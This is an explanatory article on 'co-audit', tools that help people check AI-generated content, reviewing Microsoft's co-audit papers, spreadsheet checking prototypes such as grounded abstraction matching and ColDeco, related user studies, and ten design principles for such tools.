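# Co-audit: tools that help people check AI-generated content

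## What co-audit is and why its authors say checking needs tools

In co-audit, a person uses a tool to help check AI-generated content. The term comes from twelve researchers at Microsoft. In *Co-audit*, Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues (2023) observed that software makers increasingly warn people to check the output of large language models (LLMs), the AI models that write text or code on request. As this output grows more complex, it gets harder to check, and the researchers argue that people need tools to do so.

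A payroll forecast shows why checking is difficult. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) tests how well AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, build financial spreadsheets. It documents an agent that entered staff's full monthly salary twice a month, on what should have been a bi-weekly schedule. For an employee who earns $5,000 a month, the forecast shows $10,000 going out each month. The sheet can still look correct, because the formulas run, the columns add up, and the reader will recognise $5,000 from the employment contract.

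Failures of this general kind are common. In *GDP.xlsx*, Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026) gave 20 model configurations 70 workplace requests written by professionals. Each request came with its complete workbook and a list of yes-or-no criteria, and an attempt passed only if it met every criterion. The best configuration, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of its attempts, and the median was 19.3%. Because the scoring is strict, a workbook that fails may be mostly right. There are 791 criteria, or about eleven per request, so a model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 40% of attempts. The person who receives a workbook can easily reject one that is wrong throughout, but finding one wrong answer among eleven is much harder.

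### The prompt-response-audit cycle

Gordon and colleagues define an *audit* as a person's systematic review of one AI response against their *intent*, which is what they wanted, whether or not they stated it in the request. A *co-audit* is an audit done with the help of a tool, which may or may not use AI. The response comes from a *copilot*, their word for any software through which people interact with generative AI, by typing or by clicking.

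The audit is the last step of a loop. Suppose a manager wants a payroll forecast for staff who are paid twice a month. She turns this intent into a prompt. The copilot generates a response, often with a warning that it may contain errors. She then audits the response and comes to one or more of these conclusions:

- She is satisfied, and the loop ends.
- The response contains a mistake, such as the doubled salaries. She corrects it by hand, or changes the prompt and asks again.
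- Her intent was itself mistaken. Looking at the forecast, she realises that she needed the full cost of employment, taxes included, and had only wanted salaries. She revises the intent, and then either the prompt or the spreadsheet.

The loop ends when the user is satisfied, whether or not the response is correct. If a manager glances at the doubled payroll and finds it plausible, she stops there, and the mistake goes into the budget. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how well she does the third step.

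The first step, asking the model, already has plenty of support. Prompt engineering is the craft of wording requests so that a model answers them well, and some tools help with it, for instance by automatically adding information about the user's table to the prompt. Co-audit is meant to give similar help with checking the answers. On the Microsoft Research podcast *Abstracts*, Andy Gordon said the group had not thought of pairing the two before it met to discuss the subject (Huizinga, Gordon and Negreanu, 2023).

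That meeting was a one-day internal workshop at Microsoft in May 2023. The report came out in October, and a revised version followed for the February 2024 meeting of PLATEAU, a workshop on programming languages and human-computer interaction. The revision is more careful about what a tool should be looking for. Both versions define a *mistake* as any part of a response that does not match the intent, and in the revision Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues draw out a consequence: "Cairo is the capital of Egypt" is true, and it is still a mistake if the prompt asked for the capital of Eritrea. (It may even be a useful mistake, if the user is compiling a list of African capitals.)

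Whether bias counts as a mistake also depends on what the user expected and wanted. A user might ask for a summary of some documents about affirmative action at universities and receive one that is prejudiced against a particular group. The prejudice is a mistake if the user assumed that a good summary is even-handed. It is not a mistake if the documents themselves lean that way and the user wanted a faithful account of them, or if the user knew that the model was biased and wanted biased content. On this view, a co-audit tool helps to remove bias only as far as the user wants. The position is consistent, but such a tool protects the user from the AI and does nothing for the people whom a deliberately slanted summary describes.

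The revised paper also sets aside the third outcome of the loop, in which the user's intent was mistaken. In its example, a user asks for a polite email and gets a draft containing the word "demand", which a tool flags as possibly impolite. The user decides that the word is fine and realises that they wanted a formal email. Gordon and colleagues regard this as a welcome side effect. People refine their intentions in many ways, including by putting an idea into words, and not all of them involve checking. The revised paper therefore keeps to the case where the intent is right and the response is wrong. Even then, a tool may have little more than the prompt to go on, because the intent is in the user's head.

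### Why a warning is not enough

A copilot that warns of possible errors leaves the checking to the user, which Gordon and colleagues call "a lot to ask of unassisted users" in their revised paper. They fear that people audit poorly, but they did not measure it. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) cites earlier studies that came closer to measuring it, in which users of data analysis tools felt overwhelmed by reviewing AI responses and struggled to notice where the output departed from their intent. It also cites an explanation, that people accept what they are given when engaging with the output takes more effort than it seems to be worth. If that is right, a bare warning does little because it doesn't reduce the effort of checking, which a tool might do.

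Gordon and colleagues think that mistakes are hard to eliminate entirely when the response is generated, and there is still evidence for this three years later, despite newer models. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models named software packages that do not exist. The rates ran from 3.63% to 5.02% of all packages mentioned, no better than the best rate in a comparable 2024 study, 3.59%. None of the five is among the strongest models of late 2026, so these figures are a poor guide to how the best models perform. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), hallucinations (invented content that a model presents as fact) were also still turning up in the court filings of prominent law firms in April 2026.

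Checking an AI's work also differs from checking a colleague's. Someone reviewing a human-written summary can decide where to look based on whether its author seems well-meaning or hostile, or tends to leave things out or overstate. An LLM has no motive to reason from, and the reviewer has to worry much more about whether the facts are in the source at all. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026), a study of a collection of spreadsheet disasters, makes the related point that AI may reduce slips in formulas, such as mistyped syntax, while introducing systematic errors that recur. These can be harder to notice, because a generated formula that is wrong in all 200 rows leaves no odd cell among its neighbours, as a single typing mistake would. The study mentions co-audit interfaces as one possible defence.

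The contrast can be overdrawn. *MBABench-2.0* also describes a comparison that a junior analyst could easily have made, between a gross profit that included other operating income and a budget figure that excluded it. The argument from differing patterns is also the least tested part of the case, since Gordon and colleagues offer no data for it.

Someone who finds a mistake must then decide what to do about it. The manager with the doubled payroll does not know whether the AI misread the pay schedule, or read it correctly and wrote a bad formula. If it misread the schedule, she should probably reword her prompt. If the formula is wrong, she may do better to fix it herself, and for some tasks it makes sense to stop using the AI altogether. If a colleague had done the work, she would just ask what had happened. Copilots encourage people to express themselves as they would to a colleague, but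 it is no longer clear who is responsible for a misunderstanding. Gordon and colleagues conclude that a co-audit tool should help people decide how to respond to an error as well as find it. The two spreadsheet tools in their paper are meant to do this by describing generated code in plain language.

### Where it matters, and to whom

Co-audit tools are most needed where correctness is important and errors have consequences. Gordon and colleagues single out technology, healthcare and finance, with tasks such as code review, prescription calculations and investments. They are less sure about creative work, which often has no definitively right answer, but they think a tool that pointed out weak spots in a draft novel would still be useful. They do not expect one tool to serve all these purposes, so the paper describes eight dimensions along which needs vary and offers ten design principles.

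They also suggest that co-audit may matter most to people with little confidence in their own abilities. In the 2023 report, they support this with a story from Michael Hilton, who had introduced a code-generating language model to a software engineering class. Self-confident students accepted or rejected its suggestions decisively, while less confident students found it intimidating and got stuck trying to understand code that was simply bad. Gordon said on the podcast that this is an anecdote from social media. He added that peer-reviewed studies show a similar effect, but the studies of self-confidence cited in the report concern decisions made with non-generative AI. The revised paper keeps the conclusion but omits the story.

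### What counts as co-audit

ChatProtect is the paper's example from outside spreadsheets. Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, built it on the observation that two contradictory sentences cannot both be true. The system takes a sentence from a response and has the model write it again, given the same preceding text and with one fact left blank. It then asks a model whether the two versions contradict each other. If they do, a further request removes the conflicting detail. In one case ChatGPT had written that the computer vision researcher William T. Freeman was born on August 15, 1955, in the United States. The second time it gave the year as 1960. The system cut the sentence down to his having been born in the United States. (The correct year was 1957, so ChatGPT had been wrong twice.)

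In tests on encyclopedia-style descriptions, ChatGPT contradicted itself in 17.7% of its sentences. With ChatGPT also acting as the judge, the detector caught 83% of the contradictions, and 84% of the contradictions it reported were real. These are good results, but contradictions are only some of the errors. Mündler and colleagues acknowledge that the detector will always miss a false answer that the model gives every time. This kind of check would also miss an agent's misreading of a pay schedule if the agent made the same mistake on every run.

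ChatProtect is a co-audit tool because the user can inspect individual sentences and see what the system did to them. Automatic deletion alone would not meet the definition, because no person would be checking anything.

Gordon and colleagues do not count CheckMate as a co-audit tool, because it gave people almost no help in judging the AI's replies beyond displaying the formulas legibly. Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2023) created it in *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* to compare three models as assistants in proving undergraduate-level theorems. Participants, who ranged from students to professors, audited the models by chatting with them and rating each reply for correctness and helpfulness, and CheckMate recorded the ratings.

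The ratings are still some of the better evidence that people need help. Some participants who had little confidence that they could solve a problem themselves rated a wrong answer as completely correct. Collins and colleagues report instances of this but no overall rate, and their advice to mathematicians begins with "Pay attention!" This failure differs from the one in Hilton's classroom, where the students got stuck on bad code.

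Co-audit always concerns a particular response. This distinguishes it from an *algorithmic audit*, in which investigators query a system repeatedly to learn about its inner workings and its effects on the world, and from benchmarks, the standard test sets researchers use to score whole models. A finance department may know from *GDP.xlsx* that the best model tested fails about six times in ten, but it still has to find out whether the workbook it received this morning is one of the failures. The 2023 report did not apply this distinction strictly, since it counted CheckList, a tool developers use to test the general behaviour of language software, as an apparent case of co-audit. The revision no longer mentions CheckList.

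In Gordon and colleagues' account of co-audit, a person does the auditing, using tools. They considered defining the term as a human and an AI auditing their work together, but rejected that definition on the grounds that describing software as a collaborator can mislead.

Gordon and colleagues concede that little of this is new. Researchers in explainable AI, who try to make the behaviour of AI systems intelligible to users, had long studied how to help people detect and correct errors. Lim and Dey's 2009 list of what users want to know about a system already included why it did something, why it did not do something else, and how certain it was. Gordon and colleagues say the change is in how much control the user has. Someone who trained an email spam filter was shaping the model and could expect it to improve over time. A copilot user can steer individual responses through the prompt but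 does not help build the model. Users have to correct each response separately, and they now ask for responses more often and for more kinds of work.

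## Checking a generated spreadsheet calculation, step by step

Gordon and colleagues describe two Excel add-ins, both research prototypes from 2023, as examples of co-audit. In either one, the user opens a table and types a request, such as "calculate average mission length". The add-in combines the request and the table into a prompt and sends it to Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. Codex returns a few lines of Python, which the add-in runs to add a new column to the sheet. The user never sees the Python, because the add-ins were designed for spreadsheet users who may not program at all and would get little from reading it.

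OpenAI has since withdrawn the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023) reported OpenAI's March 2023 announcement that access would end on March 23. OpenAI later gave the name to other models, and its *Deprecations* page records the end of one of them, gpt-5-codex, in July 2026. The old Codex made the mistakes described below, and newer models would avoid many of them. The checking methods work on generated code from any model, but they handle only one calculation on one table, whereas agents now build whole workbooks.

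### Turning the code back into English

Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) built the first tool, described in *What It Wants Me To Say*, to address a problem they call abstraction matching. People can phrase a request in many ways, but only some reliably lead the model to the right code. Someone who doesn't know what the model can do has to guess how much detail to give and which words to use. The tool's remedy, *grounded abstraction matching*, is to translate the generated code back into short numbered steps in English, called a *grounded utterance*. The user can edit these steps and submit them as a new request. The steps therefore have to explain the code and also make the system do the same thing again if the user submits them unchanged.

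In the running example, a journalist has a table of NASA astronauts that lists each person's total hours in space and, in a single cell, their missions, separated by commas. She asks for the average mission length. Most of the new column looks fine, but some cells are empty, so she reads the steps beside the sheet. The second step is "column Space Flight (hr) divided by count 'STS' from column Missions". The code counts missions by counting occurrences of "STS", the letters that begin the names of space shuttle flights. An astronaut who never flew on the shuttle has a count of zero, and dividing by zero leaves the cell empty.

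| Astronaut | Hours in space | Missions | Count of "STS" | Generated average | Correct average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Adamson | 334 | STS-28, STS-43 | 2 | 167 | 167 |
| Buzz Aldrin | 289 | Gemini 12, Apollo 11 | 0 | (empty) | 144.5 |
| Joseph Acaba | 3,307 | STS-119, ISS-31/32 | 1 | 3,307 | 1,653.5 |

Acaba's cell is the dangerous one. He flew two missions, one on the shuttle and one to the International Space Station on a Russian Soyuz, and the code counts only the first. His average comes out twice as long as it should be, and nothing in the cell gives this away. Of the 23 astronauts in the table, the rule gets 17 right, leaves three empty and silently doubles the average of three. (One of those three, Joseph P. Allen, is there because someone typed "ST-5" for "STS-5".)

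The journalist rewrites the step to count the commas and add one. Acaba's entry has one comma, so the new code divides his hours by two.

She looked only because some cells were empty. If the table had left out Aldrin, Neil Armstrong and William Anders, whose flights all came before the shuttle, every cell would have held a number. The step would still have been visible, and anyone who knows that astronauts also fly on other spacecraft could have spotted the error in it.

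A conventional program does the translating, without a language model. It parses the Python and works out the type of each part, because similar-looking code can mean different things. For example, `df['Missions']` picks out a column, while `df['Missions'].str[0]` picks out the first character of each cell in it. The program has a stock phrase for each operation. It turns a chain of operations into a list of steps, and a division into a single step that names both sides. Liu and colleagues also replaced "string" with "text" and "mean" with "average" for non-programmers. Python numbers the items in a list from zero, so the tool adds one to each position before displaying it and subtracts one before sending the request back.

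Fixed rules keep the steps close to the code, but the English can still be ambiguous. One participant in the user study asked for hours divided by the number of items in the missions column. Codex wrote code that divided the hours by the number of commas and then added 1, which gives 3,308 for Acaba. The step read "divided by count ',' from column Missions + 1", which most people would read as the correct calculation. The participant put brackets around the count and the 1 and resubmitted the step, but the steps came back with identical wording because the translation leaves out brackets.

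The tool can't display steps when Codex writes out answers instead of calculating them. This happened with another participant, for whom Codex wrote out 23 averages. Acaba's average was right this time, but ten of the others were wrong, and no cell was empty. The tool failed to produce steps for 13 of the 159 queries from people using it in the study.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the steps work as requests. They generated code from a query, turned it into steps, submitted the steps unchanged and compared the two results. The results matched for 85.7% of 126 queries based on spreadsheet questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and for 84.8% of 191 queries typed by study participants. The test measures only consistency, so the "STS" formula would pass if its steps produced the same wrong averages again.

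### Did the steps help?

The user study compared two groups of 12. One group had the grounded steps. The other had a version of the tool with general prompting advice, which was to break the task into steps themselves, specify the kind of output they expected, and confirm that the request didn't depend on background knowledge.

All 24 people completed all three tasks. Those with the grounded steps took longer on average (32 minutes 38 seconds against 27 minutes 51 seconds) and needed more queries on every task (4.5 against 2.4 on the third). The differences in time, number of queries, and people's ratings of the workload and the tool's usability were not statistically significant.

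The evidence for the steps therefore comes from how people worked and what they told the researchers. One task was to find how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won, and Codex often counted the games it had hosted. That gives three for the table of 24 games, but the right answer is one. A user who saw only the "3" could not tell that it was wrong. One participant recalled of the steps, "immediately, I saw that it picked from the 'Host City'", and redirected the tool to the column of winners.

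In another task, participants had to find houses that met three conditions, and Codex often handled only one or two of them. People who could read the steps were more likely to recognise this as a partial answer and build on it, while the others tended to discard it and try something else. Liu and colleagues argue that the extra queries came from people making progress in stages. Participants also reported more confidence and a better sense of what to ask for.

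This is decent evidence that the steps help people recover from an error they have noticed. It is much weaker evidence that the steps help people notice errors they would otherwise have missed. The tables had only 20 to 30 rows, few enough to check by eye, and because everybody succeeded, neither group could have caught more mistakes than the other. Five people had tried an earlier prototype without guidance, and after an error they reworded their request about twice before giving up. But that trial was informal and used early versions of the tasks, so those five people can't serve as a comparison group.

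### Following the data with ColDeco

A calculation may fail on some of the data even when its steps describe exactly what the user wanted. Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues designed the second tool, *ColDeco*, for this problem. Microsoft presented it alongside FxD, a debugger for ordinary spreadsheet formulas.

Their example is a table of eleven people with separate columns for first, middle and last names. An analyst asks for a column of initials, and Codex writes:

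```
df["Abbreviation"] = df["First Name"].str[0]
                   + df["Middle Name"].str[0]
                   + df["Last Name"].str[0]
```

ColDeco describes this in English as taking the first character of each name and joining the characters, much as the first tool would. The description matches what the analyst asked for and the first few rows look right, but two people have no middle name, and their initials are missing altogether.

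The analyst can find out why by splitting the calculation into *helper columns*, extra columns that hold intermediate values. Many spreadsheet users build these by hand to make sense of a long formula. ColDeco builds them by splitting the outermost operation. The code has the form (a + b) + c, so the first click produces one column for a + b (the first two initials together) and one for c (the last initial). A second click splits a + b. Splitting stops when a piece contains no calculation that would yield a new column.

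| Name | First initial | Middle initial | First two joined | Last initial | Abbreviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christopher Michael Fleming | C | M | CM | F | CMF |
| William Smith | W | EMPTY | EMPTY | S | EMPTY |

The leftmost error in the second row occurs because the cell is empty and has no first character. Python returns an error value there, and joining anything to an error value gives another error value.

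In a table of eleven rows, the analyst would probably have spotted the gaps anyway. For longer tables, ColDeco has *summary rows*, each representing a group of rows that the calculation treats alike. The tool tags any value that is an error, an empty text, "true" or a positive number. In a column with no more than three different texts, each text also counts as its own tag. Rows whose tags match in every column, including all the possible helper columns, form one group. The rows for William Smith and Sarah Rice both have an "empty" tag for the middle name and an "error" tag in three of the calculated columns. The other nine rows have no tags. The side pane shows one example from each group, so the missing initials are hard to overlook.

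### An error that summary rows can miss

Ferdowsi and colleagues did not try ColDeco on the astronaut table, but a reader can apply their published rules to it by hand. The hours, the count of "STS" and the final average are all positive numbers for all 20 astronauts who flew on the shuttle, including Acaba, whether their averages are right or wrong. The three astronauts with empty cells have a count of zero, which puts them in separate groups. The summary rows would therefore separate out the error the journalist had already noticed.

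The rules also tag columns that play no part in the calculation, so Acaba is in a group of eight men who have flown on the shuttle and walked in space. The group includes all three of the silently doubled averages and five correct ones. Whether the user notices a problem depends on which of the eight the tool displays. If it is Thomas Akers, with 814 hours, four missions and an average of 203.5, nothing looks wrong. If it is Acaba, an attentive user might wonder how someone with two missions can have an average equal to his total. The tags only distinguish errors from numbers and zero from positive numbers, so 3,307 gets the same tag as the correct average, 1,653.5. A helper column would at least show a count of 1 next to Acaba's two missions, for anyone who looked at that row.

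A smaller problem in the same exercise is that Ellen Baker, the only woman in the table, gets a group to herself, although her average is correct and her sex doesn't affect it. The side pane leaves out columns that the calculation doesn't use, so the user would not see what sets her apart. People who tried ColDeco found the groups puzzling. One said near the end, "I still don't know what it means," and another asked for the tool to state how the groups differed.

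### How often people found the fault

The ColDeco study tested whether people could tell a correct program from a faulty one. Each of 24 participants, most of them with at least moderate programming experience, checked four generated columns, with up to seven minutes for each. The researchers supplied the prompts. Two of the programs were correct. One calculated purchase totals after discounts, and the other calculated the length of events in hours. The other two programs had bugs that affected a small number of rows. One was supposed to mark popular or highly rated television shows, and the other was supposed to round book prices so that they ended in 4, 5 or 9. Participants had the English descriptions and summary rows for all four tasks, and helper columns for two.

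Participants gave the right verdict in 43 of 48 attempts on the correct programs, but in only 20 of 48 on the faulty ones, where they got 12 wrong and ran out of time on the other 16. The result on faulty programs matters more for a checking tool, because a person who approved everything without checking would have scored 48 out of 48 on the correct programs. Even among the attempts on faulty programs that finished in time, more than a third ended in a wrong diagnosis.

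Helper columns did not visibly improve people's diagnoses. On the television task, six of the 12 people with the columns gave a wrong diagnosis, compared with three of the 12 without them. The difference was not statistically significant. Ferdowsi and colleagues doubt that the columns misled anyone, since people who had them were also less confident in their answers on this task. They point instead to the program, a chain of if-else conditions with the bug in the last one. Users had to expand the calculation four times to reach it, and by then the sheet was full of columns they didn't need. On the book-price task, the two groups did about equally well, with five people right in one and six in the other.

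The participants nevertheless liked the tool. On a five-point scale, they rated the usefulness of the summary rows 4.6 on average, and that of the descriptions and the values in the helper columns 4.5 each. One called the helper columns a "show-your-work button". Evidently people can find a tool useful and still miss faults, so ratings like these are a poor substitute for counting the faults they miss.

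Ferdowsi and colleagues blame the time limit and the harder tasks, and tentatively conclude that users could diagnose such programs correctly with more time. They may be right, but time pressure explains the 16 attempts that ran out of time better than the 12 in which people settled on a wrong answer before the seven minutes were up. People who check spreadsheets at work are often in a hurry too. Most participants also had more programming experience than the typical spreadsheet user, which might be expected to help them.

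The study had no comparison group working without ColDeco. The researchers knew of no comparable tool, and thought that having its features would "likely be trivially better" than having no debugging tool. Participants correctly diagnosed only 20 of 48 faulty programs, so that assumption needed testing. The study cannot rule out that some people would have done just as well by sorting the new column and looking through it.

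## Choosing and designing a checking tool

The two Excel add-ins check a single generated column for someone who may not program. Someone designing a tool for another job has to start from that job, and Gordon and colleagues list eight things to find out about it. The answers can differ widely in practice. For example, a department head might ask a copilot to add up 40 budget lines for a board meeting, while a data analyst might ask for 400 lines of Python to explore why customers leave.

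| Dimension | Budget total | Analysis code |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of detecting an error | A wrong total looks like a right one, but anyone can add the lines again | The code may run smoothly and still be wrong, and finding out takes careful reading |
| Cost of an error | High, if the board sets spending by it | Low during exploration, high once someone acts on the result |
| Frequency of audit | Once, before the meeting | After every change, perhaps many times a day |
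| How well defined a right answer is | One correct figure | Many acceptable programs, and open choices such as who counts as having left |
| User's expertise | Knows the budget, may not program | Reads Python |
| Role of the AI | An assistant with a delegated task | A partner writing code alongside the analyst |
| Scale | One figure from 40 lines | Hundreds of lines, often rewritten |
| Collaboration | The finance office can confirm the lines | A colleague can review the code before anyone uses the results |

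The budget tool runs once, so it can be thorough. It should recalculate the total with an ordinary sum and list the lines the formula included. If the formula stops a row short, the department head will see 39 lines where she expected 40, which she can understand without knowing how to program.

A tool that needed this much attention after every change to the analysis code would frustrate the analyst. Something closer to a spelling checker would suit her better, such as a count of the customers left after each step. If 10,000 customers go into a step that combines two tables and 9,400 come out, she can decide whether 600 should have been dropped. She can leave a fuller review until she wants to share the results.

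The answers may change during a job. Gordon and colleagues point out that the same formula error can be harmless in an exploratory analysis and catastrophic in a major business decision, and that software has trouble detecting which situation applies. The user will probably have to specify this, for instance by marking a workbook as ready for the board.

The AI's role changes what the user is checking. GitHub Copilot writes code for a programmer, who needs to know if the code is correct. The meeting coach in Microsoft Teams criticises how a person behaves in meetings, and that person needs to know if the criticism is fair.

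### Where the ten principles come from

The eight dimensions help describe a job, and the paper's ten principles are advice on what to build for it. The principles came out of the May 2023 workshop, whose participants all worked for Microsoft, some on copilot products and some in research. The first two authors drafted the list and invited everyone else to edit it. Gordon and colleagues adapted the tenth principle from a proposal for getting software developers to use formal methods, mathematical techniques for proving that a program does what it should.

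The paper illustrates the principles but does not test the list as a whole. Several of the illustrations are Microsoft's own research. The list is best read as advice from experienced people, with each principle judged by the evidence behind it, which varies a lot.

### Can a model check its own work?

The first principle is "Don't rely just on the LLM to co-audit itself." The paper's example is a lawyer who used ChatGPT to write a legal motion that contained invented cases, rulings and quotations. To check, the lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real. It answered that they were, and that "reputable legal databases" contained them. The lawyer filed the motion, and in 2023 the judge imposed a fine.

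The second question was unlikely to help, because the model that answered it was the same one that had invented the cases, and the lawyer had given it no outside information, such as the results of a database search.

People also trust a model's descriptions of its own work when they didn't ask for them. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) had programmers judge five AI-written programs for finding the most common pair of letters in a text. In a tie, the program was supposed to return the pair that came first alphabetically. One participant chose a program partly because of its comments, the plain-English notes that accompany code. According to the opening comment, the program settled ties alphabetically, but the code did not.

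Models have improved a lot since then, so the principle could be out of date. Even in 2023, self-checking worked fairly well on narrow tasks, such as ChatProtect's search for contradictions.

More recent evidence comes from the research group Epoch AI, which gives models tasks from its own staff's work and grades them as it would grade a person. In an October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, ranging from graphic design to short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leading models scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, met the standard for employees. The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

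That preference is a serious problem for self-review, because a model that ranks its own draft above a better one will tend to approve that draft. But judging the quality of research is different from checking a sum, so the finding does not show that these models would miss a wrong formula, or how well one model reviews another's work. A second model should at least avoid this bias because it did not write the draft, although it may misread a request in the same way as the first.

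So the principle still looks sound, particularly because the word "just" allows a model to be one checker among several. For the lawyer's motion, a model could pick out every citation and a program could look each one up in a legal database. The lawyer could then read the cases that exist to see whether they support the argument.

### Combining a model with fixed rules

*A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models* (Cheng, 2026) combines a language model with static analysis, in which a conventional program examines formulas by fixed rules. In one example, a sales table has 909 rows of data, and the last column multiplies price by quantity in every row. The program describes that column with one formula, the column's data type and a few values from the top and bottom. The model, GPT-4.1, receives this summary before any detailed data.

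Cheng tried 50 requests, three times each. Without the summary, the model failed at least once on 22 of them. With it, the model answered 16 of those 22 correctly every time. The real gain is probably somewhat smaller, because Cheng selected the 22 for their failures, and some would have gone better on another attempt anyway. Cheng's company also sells the software.

This experiment was about helping a model read spreadsheets. Cheng proposes using static analysis to check generated formulas before the user sees them, but did not test this. It could catch a formula that adds text to a number, whichever model wrote it. It would miss the doubled payroll and the astronaut Joseph Acaba's doubled average, because every value in those calculations is a number of the right kind.

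To catch errors like these, a program needs something to compare the result with. Cheng cites a 2025 proposal by Thorne and Sarkar that users should write down the results they expect before they ask for a formula. If the journalist had worked out by hand that Acaba's average should be 1,653.5 hours, software could have rejected the "STS" formula at once. But the formula was right for 17 of the 23 astronauts, so checking one astronaut at random would have exposed the error 26% of the time, and checking three would have done so 62% of the time.

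### Sources, existing checkers and a second person

Three other principles also bring in something from outside the model. One is to cite reliable sources, as Bing, Bard and a Wikipedia plug-in for ChatGPT were already doing in 2023. A citation gives the user something to look up, but it may be made up, as in the lawyer's motion, and even a real source may not support the sentence it is attached to. A person or a tool still has to check the sources.

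Another principle is to use tools that people already have for checking human work. One example is FxD, Microsoft's formula debugger, which works the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the formula. It breaks the calculation into steps, colours the part that changes at each step, and updates as the user edits. If a formula looks something up in another table, FxD can preview that table.

A formula debugger can check a copilot's output only if the copilot produces ordinary formulas, and the two Excel add-ins generated Python. Older checkers may also be designed to catch the wrong errors, such as a cell that doesn't match its neighbours, when an AI is more likely to get the whole column wrong.

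Gordon and colleagues also suggest that a second person, such as a colleague or a paid online worker, help check the content that the first user generates. Someone who hasn't spent half an hour prompting the copilot for an answer may be more willing to doubt it. But the second person may not know what the first one wanted. For example, a reviewer who has only the payroll forecast cannot tell that the manager meant to include taxes. The manager would have to write down her intent, which might be useful in itself. The paper cites no study of how well such pairs perform.

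### Directing the user's attention

Better evidence supports the advice to point people to the most likely error. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) asked 120 people to choose between two SUVs for use as a delivery vehicle, three times. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space for its length. Participants looked up the measurements with a search tool based on GPT-3.

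The researchers supplied the model with the correct measurements for the first two choices, but for the third they withheld them from each person's first search. The tool then often gave one vehicle's cargo space with the rear seats up, when the task called for the larger figure with the seats folded down.

One group saw the answers as plain text. A second group saw numbers highlighted in red if the model had generated them with a probability of 50% or less. A third group saw the same red highlights, with the other numbers highlighted in green.

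| Highlighting | Chose the right vehicle (third task) | Average number of searches (third task) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 2.2 |
| Red only | 53% | 3.0 |
| Red and green | 58% | 3.6 |

The highlighting more than doubled the success rate, but there were only two vehicles to choose from, so guessing would have been right half the time. The wrong figure had misled people, and the highlighting did little more than offset this. Many participants asked for the full comparison in their first search. When the answer was wrong, about half of those with highlighting (15 of 31) followed it up properly, compared with two of the 19 without it.

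Gordon and colleagues write that highlighting reduced the time people took to spot incorrect information, but Spatharioti and colleagues report that people with highlighting took longer to decide on the third task because they searched again. One would expect this if the highlighting worked, but it means that better checking took more time.

The researchers also set up the third task so that the model would tend to give wrong numbers a low probability. In ordinary use, a model can give a wrong number a high probability, and a green highlight would then mislead the user. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) casts doubt on this signal. In that study, 30 programmers worked with AI-written code. They finished faster and made more targeted edits when the highlighting marked the parts that a model predicted programmers were most likely to change.

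Once people know where to look, they need something to compare the suspicious part with, so the paper recommends linking parts of the output to the prompt or source document. *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) did this for engineers who translate written requirements into temporal logic, a notation for how a system should behave over time. Given "whenever a holds, b holds as well", the tool wrote G(a & b), which means a and b are both always true. The correct formula was G(a → b), which requires b only when a is true. The tool lists each phrase next to its piece of the formula, so the user can correct the piece for "b holds as well" and have the model rebuild the rest.

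Five experts supplied 36 sentences that they thought would be difficult. The tool translated 16 correctly at first, and 31 after up to three rounds of corrections. Cosler and colleagues made the corrections themselves and knew what each expert had meant. Their result is good evidence that links make a known error easier to repair, but it doesn't show whether an engineer would notice the error. The language model writes both the links and the formula, so a link could be wrong too. The grounded steps in the first Excel add-in avoid this problem because a conventional program writes them.

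Gordon and colleagues also advise using visuals as well as text. Their example, ConceptEVA, displays the main concepts behind a summary of a document. A reader might see that an important concept is missing, which is hard to notice in a fluent paragraph. They give no figures on whether this helps people catch more errors. Visuals probably help most with errors that stand out from their surroundings, unlike the doubled payroll, which would appear on a chart as a steady line at twice the right height.

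### Choosing between answers and asking again

Another principle is to have the user choose between several options. For example, LEAP, the Python editor that Ferdowsi and colleagues built for the letter-pair study, offers five AI-written programs. The user can insert any of them and see the values that each line produces as it runs.

Of the seventeen participants, eight had these live values, and nine had to run the code themselves and print any values they wanted to see. Across two tasks, three people accepted a wrong program and three ran out of time before reaching a judgement. All six failures were in the group without live values, but the difference was not statistically significant.

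Every participant had five options, so the study can't show whether having a choice helps, but it does suggest how a choice could go wrong. In the letter-pair task, all five programs were faulty, and someone looking for the best one may forget to check whether any is correct. Some participants without live values also found the programs hard to tell apart.

Several answers are most useful when they disagree. Two of the people who accepted a faulty program had run only one of the five programs and did not notice that others gave different results. A tool could run all five and highlight where their results differ, which would have revealed the tie.

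If none of the options works, the user has to ask again, and the paper advises teaching people to write effective prompts. The grounded steps teach this by showing the user a request that has a good chance of producing the same calculation again. But users may learn what works with one model and have to relearn it when the model changes.

### Whether checking pays

The tenth principle is that a tool should save users at least as much time each week as they spend using it. Suppose an analyst generates 20 columns a week, and two of them contain mistakes that would each take two hours to fix later. A tool that catches one of these mistakes saves her 120 minutes. If checking takes five minutes per column, she spends 100 minutes and saves 20 overall, but at seven minutes per column she spends 140 and loses 20.

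Gordon and colleagues propose measuring how widely people adopt a tool as a guide to whether it is worth their time. Low adoption would reveal a tool that is too slow to be worth using, but adoption is a poor measure of how many mistakes people catch. Participants liked ColDeco but still misjudged or ran out of time on most of the faulty programs.

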